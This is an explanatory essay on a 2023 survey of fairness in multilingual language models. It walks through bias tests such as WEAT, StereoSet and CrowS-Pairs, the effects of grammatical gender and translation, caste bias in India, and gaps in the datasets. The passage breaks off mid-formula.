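# "Fairness in Language Models Beyond English": the 2023 survey by Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury

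## What the survey covers and the terms it uses

Language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict words. Along with grammar and facts, they pick up the associations that people make between social groups and particular jobs, traits or crimes. Around 2016, researchers began building tests for these associations and methods for weakening them, mostly in English. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury, 2023) surveys the much smaller literature on other languages and on multilingual models, which are each trained on text in many languages. The three authors, who all worked at Microsoft, posted the survey as a preprint in February 2023. It appeared that May in the *Findings* of EACL, the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

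Ramesh and colleagues argue that bias tests and remedies designed for English work poorly in other languages. Many languages give every noun a grammatical gender, which interferes with tests for gender bias, and a translated test can miss prejudices that exist only where people speak the new language. They think building a new dataset for every language and culture is infeasible because there are too many of both, and they conclude that the field must move beyond its reliance on datasets that each cover a few kinds of bias. They are less definite about what should replace these datasets, and the better benchmarks they ask for, among other things, would also be datasets.

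### Two kinds of harm

The survey sorts unfairness into representational and allocational harm. Representational harm arises when a system depicts a group unfairly, whether by stereotyping it or by leaving it out. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what researchers test for, which is whether a model rates "He is likely a terrorist" as more probable than "He is likely a pacifist" after the sentence "He is Arab". Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources, opportunities or quality of service unfairly. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hiring classifier that wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

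Ramesh and colleagues add that a model can cause allocational harm to speakers of a low-resource language (one with little digital text or labelled data) just by working worse in that language, even if it never produces a stereotype. English-only research easily overlooks this. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022) describes wide gaps in what language technology can do across India's hundreds of languages, and treats those gaps as barriers to getting information and taking part online.

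If unequal quality is a harm, then choosing which model to deploy is partly a question of justice. Choudhury, the survey's third author, and Deshpande had already made this point in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (2021). They imagine a researcher comparing two multilingual models on a standard test in 15 languages. Model A does better in ten languages, model B does better in three, and they tie in two. The choice would be easy if one model did at least as well as the other in every language, which economists call Pareto dominance. Usually neither does, and Choudhury and Deshpande found that researchers then tended to compare plain averages without justifying that method.

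They propose choosing the model with the highest accuracy in its worst-served language, a rule taken from the philosopher John Rawls. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A scores 90 in English, 86 in Spanish and 52 in Swahili, while model B scores 84, 79 and 62. Model A has the higher average, 76 to 75, but the Rawlsian rule selects B because its lowest score is 62, compared with 52 for A. In symbols, the rule maximizes min_j a_j over the available models, where a_j is a model's accuracy in language j.

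Choudhury and Deshpande's argument for maximizing the minimum accuracy across languages starts from the "least difference principle". If models A and B differ in only two languages, and both of B's scores lie between A's, then B is preferable under this principle because the gap between its scores is smaller. They cite a theorem from social choice theory showing that this principle, combined with Pareto efficiency and a few consistency conditions, leaves only a model that maximizes the minimum. They also show that a developer who cares only about weighted average accuracy would choose the same model if they did not know the right weights and guarded against the worst possible ones. Both results assume that models can be mixed, using A with some probability and B otherwise. They reject strict equality of accuracy because it could favour a model that is worse overall.

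This rule is open to objection. It treats each language as a single party, so the result for a language with fifty thousand speakers can outweigh the result for one with five hundred million. It also leaves out any language with no test data, because that language has no score that could be the minimum. And it covers only accuracy, so a model could do equally well in every language and still repeat local prejudices in each of them.

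### How the tests produce a score

Researchers measure bias in two ways. Intrinsic measures use a model's internal representations or the probabilities it gives to words. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from BERT, an early language model. For the first word of "___ is a doctor", BERT gave "He" a probability of 62% and "She" 32%. Extrinsic measures use a model's output in a task. One common task is guessing people's occupations from their biographies. If a system correctly identifies the occupation of 80 of 100 male surgeons and 70 of 100 female surgeons, the gap is ten percentage points.

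The best-known intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017 and modelled on a psychological test of how quickly people associate concepts. WEAT works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words. It treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two words are related by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

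The tester picks two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w then gets a lean:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

Let X be male words, Y female words, A career words and B family words. With invented cosines:

| Target word | Mean cosine with career words | Mean cosine with family words | Lean |
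|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.45 | 0.20 | +0.25 |
| brother | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| she | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| sister | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 |

The leans of the male words add up to 0.40 and those of the female words to −0.40, so the test statistic is 0.40 − (−0.40) = 0.80. Researchers usually report an effect size instead, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of all four leans. The difference is 0.20 − (−0.20) = 0.40 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the effect size is roughly 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. An effect size of zero would mean that the male and female words had the same average lean.

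WEAT needs one fixed embedding per word, but newer models compute a different embedding for each context. A later version, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, addresses this by placing the words in supposedly neutral sentences such as "This is the ...".

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of test sentences written by paid online workers, use probabilities instead. Both contain minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the group named or in whether they fit a stereotype. StereoSet keeps the group and changes the attribute. For a sentence beginning "The girls in the class were", a model might give "quiet" a probability of 0.03 and "loud" 0.02, which would count as preferring the stereotype. StereoSet also includes a meaningless option, such as "cylindrical", to check that the model can handle the language.

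CrowS-Pairs keeps the attribute and changes the group. Since some group names are more common than others, it scores the words the two sentences share, given the word that differs. For example, with "Women cannot park" and "Men cannot park", the tester hides each shared word in turn and records the probability the model gives it. If "cannot" and "park" get 0.04 and 0.10 after "Women", and 0.03 and 0.08 after "Men", the natural logarithms add up to −5.52 and −6.03. The first total is higher, so this pair too counts towards the stereotype. For both collections, the stereotype score is the percentage of pairs that come out this way, however small the difference. If 6 pairs in 10 do, the score is 60%. The designers take 50% as ideal.

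### Why the tools were already weak in English

Ramesh and colleagues argue that these tools already had serious problems in English. One is the quality of the test items. Blodgett and colleagues listed possible flaws, from typing errors to pairs in which neither sentence expresses a stereotype. Four of the researchers then checked a random sample of 100 tests from each of several collections. They judged only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs sample free of flaws. For StereoSet, the figure was 6% for tests within a single sentence and 0% for tests that involve choosing which sentence should come next.

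Some of the items are obviously faulty. One in CrowS-Pairs is about betting on a Scottish or an American horse. In another, Vince was "poor" or "rich" and "so he had very little money", and a competent model should prefer "poor" whatever its biases. The paper's title refers to a misspelled StereoSet item about liking Norwegian salmon, which the dataset classifies under race.

The exact percentages are only rough estimates, because the samples are small and the list of flaws is long. Even ignoring the basic errors raises the shares only to between 7% and 10%. Blodgett and colleagues also found no clear argument for why an unbiased model should score 50% on these particular pairs.

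The other problem is that intrinsic scores may not predict how a model behaves in use. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this for WEAT on hundreds of trained models. They measured the bias of a set of embeddings, then raised or lowered it by removing sentences from the training text or adjusting the finished embeddings. Each time, they built a working system on the embeddings and measured its errors for different groups. The tasks were hate speech detection in English and Spanish and, in English only, coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to). The two measurements did not consistently rise and fall together, as they would have if WEAT were a good guide. In coreference resolution, there was a moderate positive correlation for embeddings made with word2vec and none for those made with fastText. In hate speech detection, the correlations showed no consistent pattern,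 and some were negative.

Delobelle and colleagues tested BERT and four related models on three extrinsic measures and reported "no tangible evidence" that intrinsic bias relates to extrinsic bias. They also found that WEAT-style results depended on the choice of "neutral" sentence, and the results from two such sentences were sometimes negatively correlated. Five models are very few for measuring a correlation, and one WEAT variant did track the occupation task closely. The third study the survey cites, *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), covers 19 models and reports that the two kinds of measure do not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatched measures and noisy test data.

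Ramesh and colleagues sum this up as a "lack of correlation", which is a little too strong, because much depends on whether the two measures use the same words and sentences. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with extrinsic ones barely correlated with them (r² = 0.025, or 2.5% of the variation explained) when the researchers computed it on a different dataset. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reruns the Goldfarb-Tarrant comparison with word lists drawn from the extrinsic tests. WEAT then correlated moderately to highly with bias in coreference, but still hardly at all with bias in hate speech detection. So an intrinsic score can be informative about a closely matched task, but researchers have to check the match each time. A literature review in *Status Association Does Not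 Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) finds that the field increasingly treats bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements".

Another reason not to discard intrinsic measures is that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, as they point out, studied only classification tasks, which bear on allocational harm. A test that fails to predict hiring errors might still be informative about the stereotypes a model would write into a story. Still, the survey's advice to measure bias in the particular use one is worried about seems right. It was hard to follow outside English because most of the test data it required did not exist.

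### The seven multilingual datasets

Ramesh and colleagues list seven fairness datasets they found beyond English. Three are from 2020, one each by Zhao and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues. The other four are from 2022, one each by Huang alone, Kaneko and colleagues, Câmara and colleagues, and Chalkidis and colleagues.

| Dataset | Languages | Measure | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
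| Zhao and colleagues | English, Spanish, German, French | Both | Gender |
| Liang and colleagues | English, Chinese | Intrinsic | Gender |
| Huang and colleagues | English, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Polish | Extrinsic | Age, country, gender, race/ethnicity |
| Huang | English, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish | Extrinsic | Gender |
| Kaneko and colleagues | German, Japanese, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, Chinese | Intrinsic | Gender |
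| Câmara and colleagues | English, Arabic, Spanish | Extrinsic | Gender, race/ethnicity, and their intersection |
| Chalkidis and colleagues | English, German, French, Italian, Chinese | Extrinsic | Gender, age, region, language, legal area |

Four of the seven datasets cover only gender, and the other three include it. None covers religion or caste. Together they cover eleven languages besides English, seven of them European. Spanish appears in five datasets, while Japanese, Russian, Indonesian and Polish appear in one each. All five datasets with an extrinsic measure use text classification, so none of them tests text that a model writes on request, such as a story or advice.

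The list is incomplete even for its date. In *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair across Languages?*, Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard built MozArt, a dataset of parallel fill-in-the-blank examples in four languages, but the table omits it. Ramesh and colleagues don't explain how they searched for papers or which ones they excluded, so it is hard to know what else they overlooked.

In a short statement of limitations, Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work in the social sciences, as well as perspectives on bias from other languages and cultures. They attribute the second risk to their own "relatively heterogeneous background" in nationality, ethnicity and field of study, though they presumably meant "homogeneous".

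## Why grammar and translation distort English bias tests

The tests described so far depend on two features of English. First, "he" and "she" show a person's gender while most nouns, articles and adjectives don't, so a tester can often change the gender in a sentence by changing one word. Second, nouns like "salary" have no grammatical gender, so if the embedding of "salary" is closer to male words than to female ones, the likely cause is the associations people make. Many languages lack one or both of these features.

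Ramesh and colleagues distinguish four kinds of gender. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with, whether or not the noun names a person. Languages with grammatical gender have between 2 and about 20 classes. Referential gender is the gender a speaker attributes to a particular person, for example by calling them "she". Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother", even when the word refers to nobody in particular. Bio-social gender covers people's physical traits, identity and expression, and the social and cultural influences on them.

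The Spanish noun "hombre" (man) is grammatically masculine and refers to a male person. "Agua" (water) is grammatically feminine, even though water isn't female. Bias researchers want to measure what a model associates with men and women, but in Spanish, grammatical gender also affects their measurements.

### Separating grammar from stereotype

Grammatical gender affects embeddings because models learn a word's meaning from the words around it. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) gives the example of two Italian near-synonyms. "Viaggio" (journey) is masculine and appears with "lungo" (long), while "gita" (trip) is feminine and appears with "lunga". These different contexts make the two nouns' embeddings less similar.

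To measure this, they used 529 pairs of inanimate nouns. In Italian, the average cosine similarity was 0.442 for pairs with the same gender and 0.385 for pairs with different genders, a gap of 0.057. The gap was only 0.009 for the English translations of the same pairs, so differences in meaning explain little of the Italian gap. In German the gap was 0.076, compared with 0.043 in English.

Grammatical gender can hide the stereotypes that a test is meant to detect. McCurdy and Serbetci (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, ran the career and family version of WEAT in four languages. They found a reliable effect in English and Dutch but not in German or Spanish. In Spanish, the test statistic was 0.13 for career and family, compared with 2.38 for grammatical gender. In German, the career effect vanished among masculine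 nouns but was strong among feminine ones, so the result could depend on which nouns the tester chose.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, proposed a way to separate the two influences in Spanish and French. They look for two directions in the space of embeddings. For the gender of people, they subtract the embeddings of pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" and find the direction that these differences mostly share. For grammatical gender, they take about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and find the direction that best separates them. It predicts the gender of other nouns correctly 92% of the time in Spanish and 83% in French. The two directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.389, because words like "hombre" are masculine in both senses. Zhou and colleagues remove the overlap by subtraction:

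d_s = d_PCA − ⟨d_PCA, d_g⟩ d_g

Here d_PCA is the direction for the gender of people, d_g is the direction for grammatical gender, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how far one vector extends along the other. If both vectors have length 1, the inner product equals their cosine, 0.389, so the formula subtracts 0.389 times d_g from d_PCA. The remainder, d_s, is at right angles to d_g.

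Along d_s, most inanimate nouns, such as the Spanish words for map and spoon, lie close to zero. "Enfermero" (male nurse) lies on the male side and "enfermera" (female nurse) on the female side. Zhou and colleagues don't count this as bias, since it is simply what the words mean. They count a difference in how far the two forms lean:

b_w = | |s(w_m)| − |s(w_f)| |

where s is the WEAT lean towards male or female words, and w_m and w_f are the masculine and feminine forms. With invented figures, if "doctor" leans 0.10 towards male words and "doctora" leans 0.18 towards female words, the bias is 0.08.

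In the Spanish embeddings, feminine occupation words lay further out than masculine ones. In a shared Spanish-English space, "abogado" (male lawyer) was closer to "lawyer" than "abogada" (female lawyer) was. This also affected translation. The researchers gave the embeddings an English occupation and a gendered Spanish hint, then measured how high the correct Spanish form ranked. On a scale where 1 means always first, masculine forms scored 0.69 and feminine forms 0.21.

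Ramesh and colleagues report this study loosely, treating the closeness of female occupation words to the female side as a sign of bias, a reading that Zhou and colleagues warn against. The asymmetry is better evidence of bias, but it also has a partly grammatical explanation. Spanish speakers often use the masculine form for people of either sex, which would pull that form's embedding towards neutral regardless of their attitudes to women doctors.

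Remedies designed for English don't remove the grammatical effect. Gonen and colleagues tried a standard one, which sets each noun's position on a he–she direction to zero. The nouns then passed a test based on that direction, but the gap between same-gender and different-gender pairs barely changed. The method removed only 17% of the difference between the Italian gap and the smaller English one.

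Neutralising the gender of the surrounding words before training worked much better. This removed 92% of the excess in Italian and all of it in German, but it required a dictionary of word forms for each language and a lot of care. The Italian "delle" ("of the", feminine), for instance, has two masculine counterparts, the common "dei" and the rarer "degli". Always switching to "degli" left a trace of the feminine in the word counts. Simpler versions of the method removed only 35% in Italian and 12% in German.

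Both studies used the older, fixed kind of embedding. Researchers are still working out how to find a grammatical gender direction when embeddings change with context, as in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026).

### When a translated pair stops working

Minimal pairs work poorly in languages that mark gender either less or more than English does. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, a review of 106 papers by Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), gives an example of each case.

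Finnish has one pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she". "He was timid" and "She was timid" therefore both become "Hän oli arka", so a bias test can't compare the two sentences in Finnish.

French has the opposite problem. "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" could become "Les femmes sont bavardes" and "Les hommes sont bavards", where the adjective changes to agree with the noun. CrowS-Pairs scores only the words that the two sentences share, which here are "les" ("the") and "sont" ("are"). The word for "talkative", which carries the stereotype, is therefore not scored.

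*An Information-Theoretic Approach and Dataset for Probing Gender Stereotypes* (Steinborn, Dufter and colleagues, 2022) replaced pronouns with names for Finnish, as in "Robert is a pilot" and "Olivia is a pilot". Translators then used common male and female names from each target language, producing 212 pairs in English, Finnish, German, Indonesian and Thai. Other researchers have used words like "man" and "woman", or dropped the affected items. Names are more flexible because every language has them, but a name can also suggest age or class, and a model may respond to that instead of gender.

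*French CrowS-Pairs* (Névéol, Dupont and colleagues, 2022) rephrased sentences to avoid grammatical agreement. Its version of the example is "Les femmes parlent à tort et à travers" (roughly, "women talk all over the place"), where only "femmes" has to change to "hommes". All four researchers were native French speakers, and one translated each sentence while another checked it. They kept 1,467 of the 1,508 original pairs and fixed many of the faults in the English, including 64 pairs in which a second change had altered the meaning.

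Rephrasing doesn't solve every case. Icelandic speakers generally call nurses of both sexes "hjúkrunarfræðingur", which is grammatically masculine, although a feminine word exists. If a model prefers the masculine word, it is hard to tell whether the preference reflects a stereotype or ordinary usage.

### What a lower score in another language means

Even if a translation avoids these problems, a model that scores lower on a bias test in Hindi than in English may not be less biased in Hindi. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether lower scores indicate less bias, using ten open models in English and seven other languages.

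The test had 362 English items. There were 200 from StereoSet, 125 from BBQ (a set of questions about social groups, here with passages that leave the answer open) and 37 that Kumar wrote. Google Translate produced the other versions. Kumar removed 37 translations in which the two options had become identical, 14 of them in Swahili and 13 in Spanish, where speakers often leave out the subject pronoun. Each remaining item received a stereotype score:

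SS = e^(ℓ⁺) / (e^(ℓ⁺) + e^(ℓ⁻))

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token (a word or piece of a word) of the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped options. A score of 0.5 means no preference. Unlike the percentage that StereoSet normally reports, this score takes account of how strong each preference is.

Rewording an item can change its score even within English. To measure this effect, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, then checked how far the averages moved. They typically moved by about 0.008. This is the noise floor, or the gap to expect when the language stays the same.

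| Language | Average score | Drop beyond that from rewording English | Correlation with English, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.536 | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 0.006 | 0.31 |
| French | 0.519 | 0.016 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Korean | 0.510 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 0.028 | 0.20 |

Every model averaged lower in every other language than in English. The drop was clearly larger than the effect of rewording in Hindi, Korean and Swahili, but only just larger in French, Chinese and Arabic. In Spanish it was too small to distinguish from noise. Most of the overall drop came from the StereoSet items.

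Across all languages, an item's English score correlated at only 0.23 with its translated score, compared with 0.48 when Kumar reworded the item in English. The lower averages therefore did not come from a uniform weakening of the English preferences. Rewording Hindi items in Hindi gave a correlation of 0.84, which suggests that the weak correlation between languages isn't just due to less reliable scores outside English.

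The 0.84 and 0.48 aren't strictly comparable, because the Hindi rewordings changed less and kept the words that distinguished the two options. A better comparison uses the same 129 items. For each extra point of preference in the original English, the score rose by 0.69 points in the reworded English and by 0.16 in the Hindi translation.

An average can approach neutral even while every preference gets stronger. Here is an invented example with two items:

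| | English score | Translated score |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Item 2 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Average distance from 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The translated average looks fairer, but the model now strongly prefers the stereotype on one item and its opposite on the other.

Something similar happened with a real item about an elderly woman setting up a smartphone. In English, all three models Kumar lists strongly preferred the version in which she needed constant help. One of them, Aya-23, kept that preference in Chinese (a score of 0.88) but reversed it in Spanish (0.32).

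Translation and rewording also weakened some preferences without reversing them. Among cases where a model leaned towards the stereotype in English, translation reversed 23% and moved 32% close to neutral, while rewording reversed 15% and moved 16% close to neutral. The average alone does not show how many preferences weakened.

Bad translation explains some of the drop. "Ebony", used as a name, became the wood in some versions, and the Hindi for "dumb" sometimes meant "mute". Kumar had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, check whether each translation preserved the contrast between the two options, and it rated 69% fully faithful. For those translations, the drop beyond the effect of rewording was 0.018, compared with 0.020 for all translations. The correlation with English rose only slightly, to 0.27. Among individual languages, only Hindi still showed a clear drop, partly because fewer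 items were left.

These results are limited because one machine translation system produced all the translations, and neither it nor the model that checked them can replace a native speaker. The models have 7 to 11 billion parameters and none is newer than 2024, so the results may not hold for today's much larger systems. Kumar also measured which sentence a model gave a higher probability, not how it would respond to a user.

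Small programming mistakes can hide the effect completely. One public release of StereoSet uses the label 0 for the anti-stereotype, which is easy to misread as the stereotype. When Kumar deliberately reintroduced this mistake and a similar one for BBQ, the English average fell to 0.49 and none of the drops was reliable.

### Whether to translate at all

Ramesh and colleagues advise against relying on direct translation, mainly because a test taken from one culture can miss what matters in another. They describe a more hopeful result from Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues (2022), whose *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages* uses existing parallel text, such as TED talks with their translations, so nobody has to write stereotypes in the new language. The method selects English sentences that contain a male or female word and measures how likely a model rates their translations.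 The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives the male sentence a higher likelihood, with more weight on pairs of similar sentences.

The evidence for this method is weaker than the survey suggests when it says the method correlates highly with human bias annotations. Across 11 English models, the scores correlated at 0.63 with CrowS-Pairs and 0.62 with StereoSet, and agreed on the direction of bias 72% of the time. Kaneko and colleagues got these figures by applying their method to sentences from those two collections, so the figures don't show how well it works on TED talks. Blodgett and colleagues also found many faults in both collections.

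A further test supports the survey's caution about machine translation. Kaneko and colleagues had native speakers translate the 262 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs into Japanese and Russian. For four Japanese models, scores from Google's translations differed from scores from the human translations by 3.4 to 9.9 points. Scores from Kaneko's own method, applied to the human translations, differed by 1.0 to 5.1 points. The human-translation scores were all within seven points of 50, so errors of this size could put a model on the wrong side of 50. Google's translations did so for three of the four models, and Kaneko's method did so for one.

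Bias scores from parallel text can also depend on which sentences are used. In *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the original study had used only about a quarter of the suitable TED sentences. When they reran the method on all of them, the score fell from above 50 to below 50 in all four non-English languages they tested. In German, it fell from 54.7 to 45.8.

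Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury also question the assumption that a translation keeps the gender of the English sentence. Kaneko and colleagues had themselves found that only about 60% of Japanese translations kept the gender, because Japanese speakers often omit the subject.

The survey's advice therefore seems right for comparing average scores between languages. Kumar's faithful translations suggest that better translation software would not be enough to fix this. Kumar could not tell whether the models have different associations in each language or whether a faithful translation still changes what an item conveys.

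The advice should not rule out translated items altogether. They gave stable scores in Hindi, and the French version of CrowS-Pairs shows that native speakers can adapt most of an English collection and improve it in the process. Researchers can use such a collection to test whether a model prefers particular stereotypes in French, provided French speakers recognise them. They would still have to collect stereotypes with no English counterpart separately.

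## Which languages, groups and stereotypes the tests leave out

Many of the prejudices that translated tests miss are local. Ramesh and colleagues' main example is caste, an inherited social rank that still affects people's lives in India and Nepal. The two countries' caste systems have similar roots, but the mix of castes and their names differ, so a list of caste names made for India would need changes for use in Nepal.

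Gender identities also vary between cultures. The Aravanis of India and the Māhūs of Hawaii have non-binary identities that probably appear very little in the text that models learn from. The Acaults of Myanmar don't distinguish between being transsexual, cross-dressing and being homosexual, so a dataset with separate categories for transgender and gay people would impose a distinction they don't make.

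A stereotype can reverse between countries. Gamboa and colleagues describe an American test item that links drug use to poor people, whereas Korean researchers found that Koreans associate it with the rich. If translators kept the American version, a model that repeated the Korean stereotype would appear unbiased on that item.

### Caste, religion and region in India

*Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* describes a test built for India. The researchers changed which Indian group a sentence mentioned, for example from "Gujarati people love food" to "Kashmiri people love food", and recorded how a standard sentiment classifier's score changed. The terms "Dalit" and "OBC" (Other Backward Classes, an official category), which both refer to historically marginalised groups, made the scores more negative. So did "Muslim" and "Hindu", while "Jain" and "Christian" made them more positive. Hindus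 are the majority in India, so the classifier's associations didn't simply match who is marginalised there.

The researchers also compared two multilingual models, mBERT and MuRIL. They counted how many of the words each model suggested were associated with male or female names. MuRIL seemed less biased than mBERT with American names but more biased with Indian names. It was trained on more Indian text, so it was better at recognising Indian names but had also picked up more stereotypes about them.

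The sentiment test used English sentences, so the gap is partly cultural and not just linguistic. Someone in Mumbai who uses a model in English still needs a test that covers caste.

Several groups have since built such tests. *IndiCASA* (2025) covers caste, religion, disability, gender and socioeconomic status in India, and *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) studies caste and religion. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses questions that hint at a person's group without naming it. When the passage left the answer open, caste had the highest average bias score of any category among open-weight models, at 0.60. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the passage settled the answer, the caste scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, so caste affected the answers mainly when the passage gave too little evidence. Haiku and Flash-Lite are their makers' smaller models,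 and the larger ones may behave differently.

These newer tests have weaknesses too. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes such as Brahmins and underrepresented marginalised ones such as Chamars. But one answer it gives as an example of harm names the Kshatriyas as the group that "constituted the nobility in India", which is close to the traditional description of that caste. *ImplicitBBQ* calls caste discrimination "specific to India", which overlooks Nepal.

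### The gaps named in 2023

Caste is one of many omissions. Ramesh and colleagues listed several broader gaps, most of which can be checked against a later review by Gamboa and colleagues. The 106 papers in that review, all published by the end of 2024, used 124 benchmarks. Counting each language in a multilingual benchmark separately gives 376 single-language tests.

| Gap named in 2023 | What Gamboa and colleagues found |
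|---|---|
| Most languages have few or no tests | 67 languages have at least one; 64% of tests are in Indo-European languages |
| Most work is about gender | 87% of papers study gender |
| Few tests combine identities, such as caste and gender | No percentage in the text, but they call this area underexplored |
| Little work covers non-binary people | 17% of papers include non-binary identities and 8% transgender ones |
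| No work covers code-switching | No category for it |

The survey named Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian as languages with few or no fairness datasets. In a later review, Gamboa and colleagues count 16 tests in Hindi, 20 in Arabic and 9 in Indonesian. These counts don't show how fast the field grew after the survey, because the review also includes older papers and tests that cover only one language.

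The 64% of tests in Indo-European languages include some in Hindi, Bengali and Persian, so not all of them are in European languages. A better sign of the imbalance is that 70% of the tests are in languages from the top two of six classes, which rank languages by how much text and labelled data they have. Of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, five have no tests, including Hausa and Javanese. Another nine have fewer than five, and five more have fewer than ten. Bengali has eight, only one more than Swedish, which has far fewer speakers.

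Gamboa and colleagues also looked at how openly researchers described their cultural choices. The researchers explained these choices in detail for 36% of the benchmarks. For another 52%, they involved people who knew the culture but did not record what those people had considered or changed. The remaining 11% showed little or no sign of attention to culture. Some of the poorly documented benchmarks may be good, but outsiders cannot tell which.

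Many multilingual people code-switch, which means they mix languages when they talk and write, for instance by starting a sentence in Hindi and finishing it in English. In 2023, Ramesh and colleagues knew of no work on bias in code-switched text. Gamboa and colleagues sorted tests by individual language, so their counts can't show whether anyone has studied this since.

### The argument that datasets cannot scale

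Ramesh and colleagues draw a large conclusion from gaps like these. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world has a very large number of languages and cultures, and they keep changing.
2. Biases differ between them, so a test for one can't stand in for a test for another.
3. Each dataset covers only a few kinds of bias.
4. Datasets that cover everything are therefore infeasible.
5. Measuring and reducing bias must therefore move beyond datasets.

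The argument also depends on the unstated premise that datasets will remain expensive to make. If a computer could quickly and cheaply produce a reliable one for any culture, the number of cultures wouldn't matter much.

The large number of cultures is hard to dispute. Gamboa and colleagues found tests for 24 kinds of bias, from age to household registration, which matters in China. A table of these 24 kinds in the 67 languages they found would have 1,608 cells. Many cells wouldn't need a test, since household registration isn't a basis for prejudice everywhere. But the table would leave out thousands of languages and combine Spanish in Spain with Spanish in Mexico. It is less clear how much biases differ between cultures, how expensive the tests must be, and whether researchers should give up on datasets if they can't cover everything.

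### How much stereotypes differ between places

The best evidence that some stereotypes are widespread comes from *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 304 stereotypes in 16 languages. The researchers recruited 43 native and fluent speakers, who wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived. The speakers translated each stereotype into English and then the other languages, and marked the regions where they recognised it. One speaker originally submitted "kids are pure at heart" in Hindi, but contributors marked it as familiar in more than 30 of the 37 regions.

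Gender stereotypes were the most widely shared. The contributors recognised 1,129 of them in at least two regions, compared with 267 about people from particular places and 154 about age. (The first figure exceeds 304, apparently because it counts each language version separately.) This overlap seems to weaken the premise that biases differ from place to place, at least for gender bias, which researchers study most.

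But this evidence has two weaknesses. Early instructions to contributors called the project "Multilingual Gender Shades" and listed gender first among the identities to write about, so more gender stereotypes may have turned up in several regions simply because the dataset contained more of them. The number of regions can also be misleading, because 19 of the 37 are Arabic-speaking countries and at least one stereotype is labelled "Arabic Countries" as a block. A single judgement may therefore have added many regions at once.

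A much larger dataset, *SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), suggests that stereotypes about nationality are less widely shared. The language model PaLM 2 generated pairs of a group and an attribute, such as "French" and "love protests", and three people in the relevant country judged whether each pair was a stereotype there. The resulting dataset contains 25,861 stereotypes in 20 languages and covers 23 countries.

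Bhutani and colleagues compared the stereotypes they had collected about nationalities with an earlier English collection, and only 949 of 9,251 matched. The overlap was 13% for Spanish in Spain and 5% for Tamil. The true overlap is probably higher, because they counted only exact matches after translation. "Lazy" and "idle" would have counted as different.

Annotators' judgements also differed between countries that share a language. All three annotators in Mexico recognised a stereotype of Guatemalans as indigenous, but none of the three in Spain did. Of 1,138 pairs judged in both Portugal and Brazil, 45% were called stereotypes by at least two annotators in Portugal, compared with 75% in Brazil. Part of this gap may exist only because the Brazilian annotators were more willing to say yes.

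Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, also compared countries that share a language, but used text that local people had already written. Sun translated only the search terms used to find Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Three native speakers had to agree that a post contained a stereotype about gender, race or religion. The final collection has 12,000 posts, with the English posts split between Canada and Australia and the Spanish posts between Spain and Mexico.

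Each of six models answered every item ten times, choosing between the stereotyped option and its opposite. The score for an item is:

B = 2|X − k/2| / k

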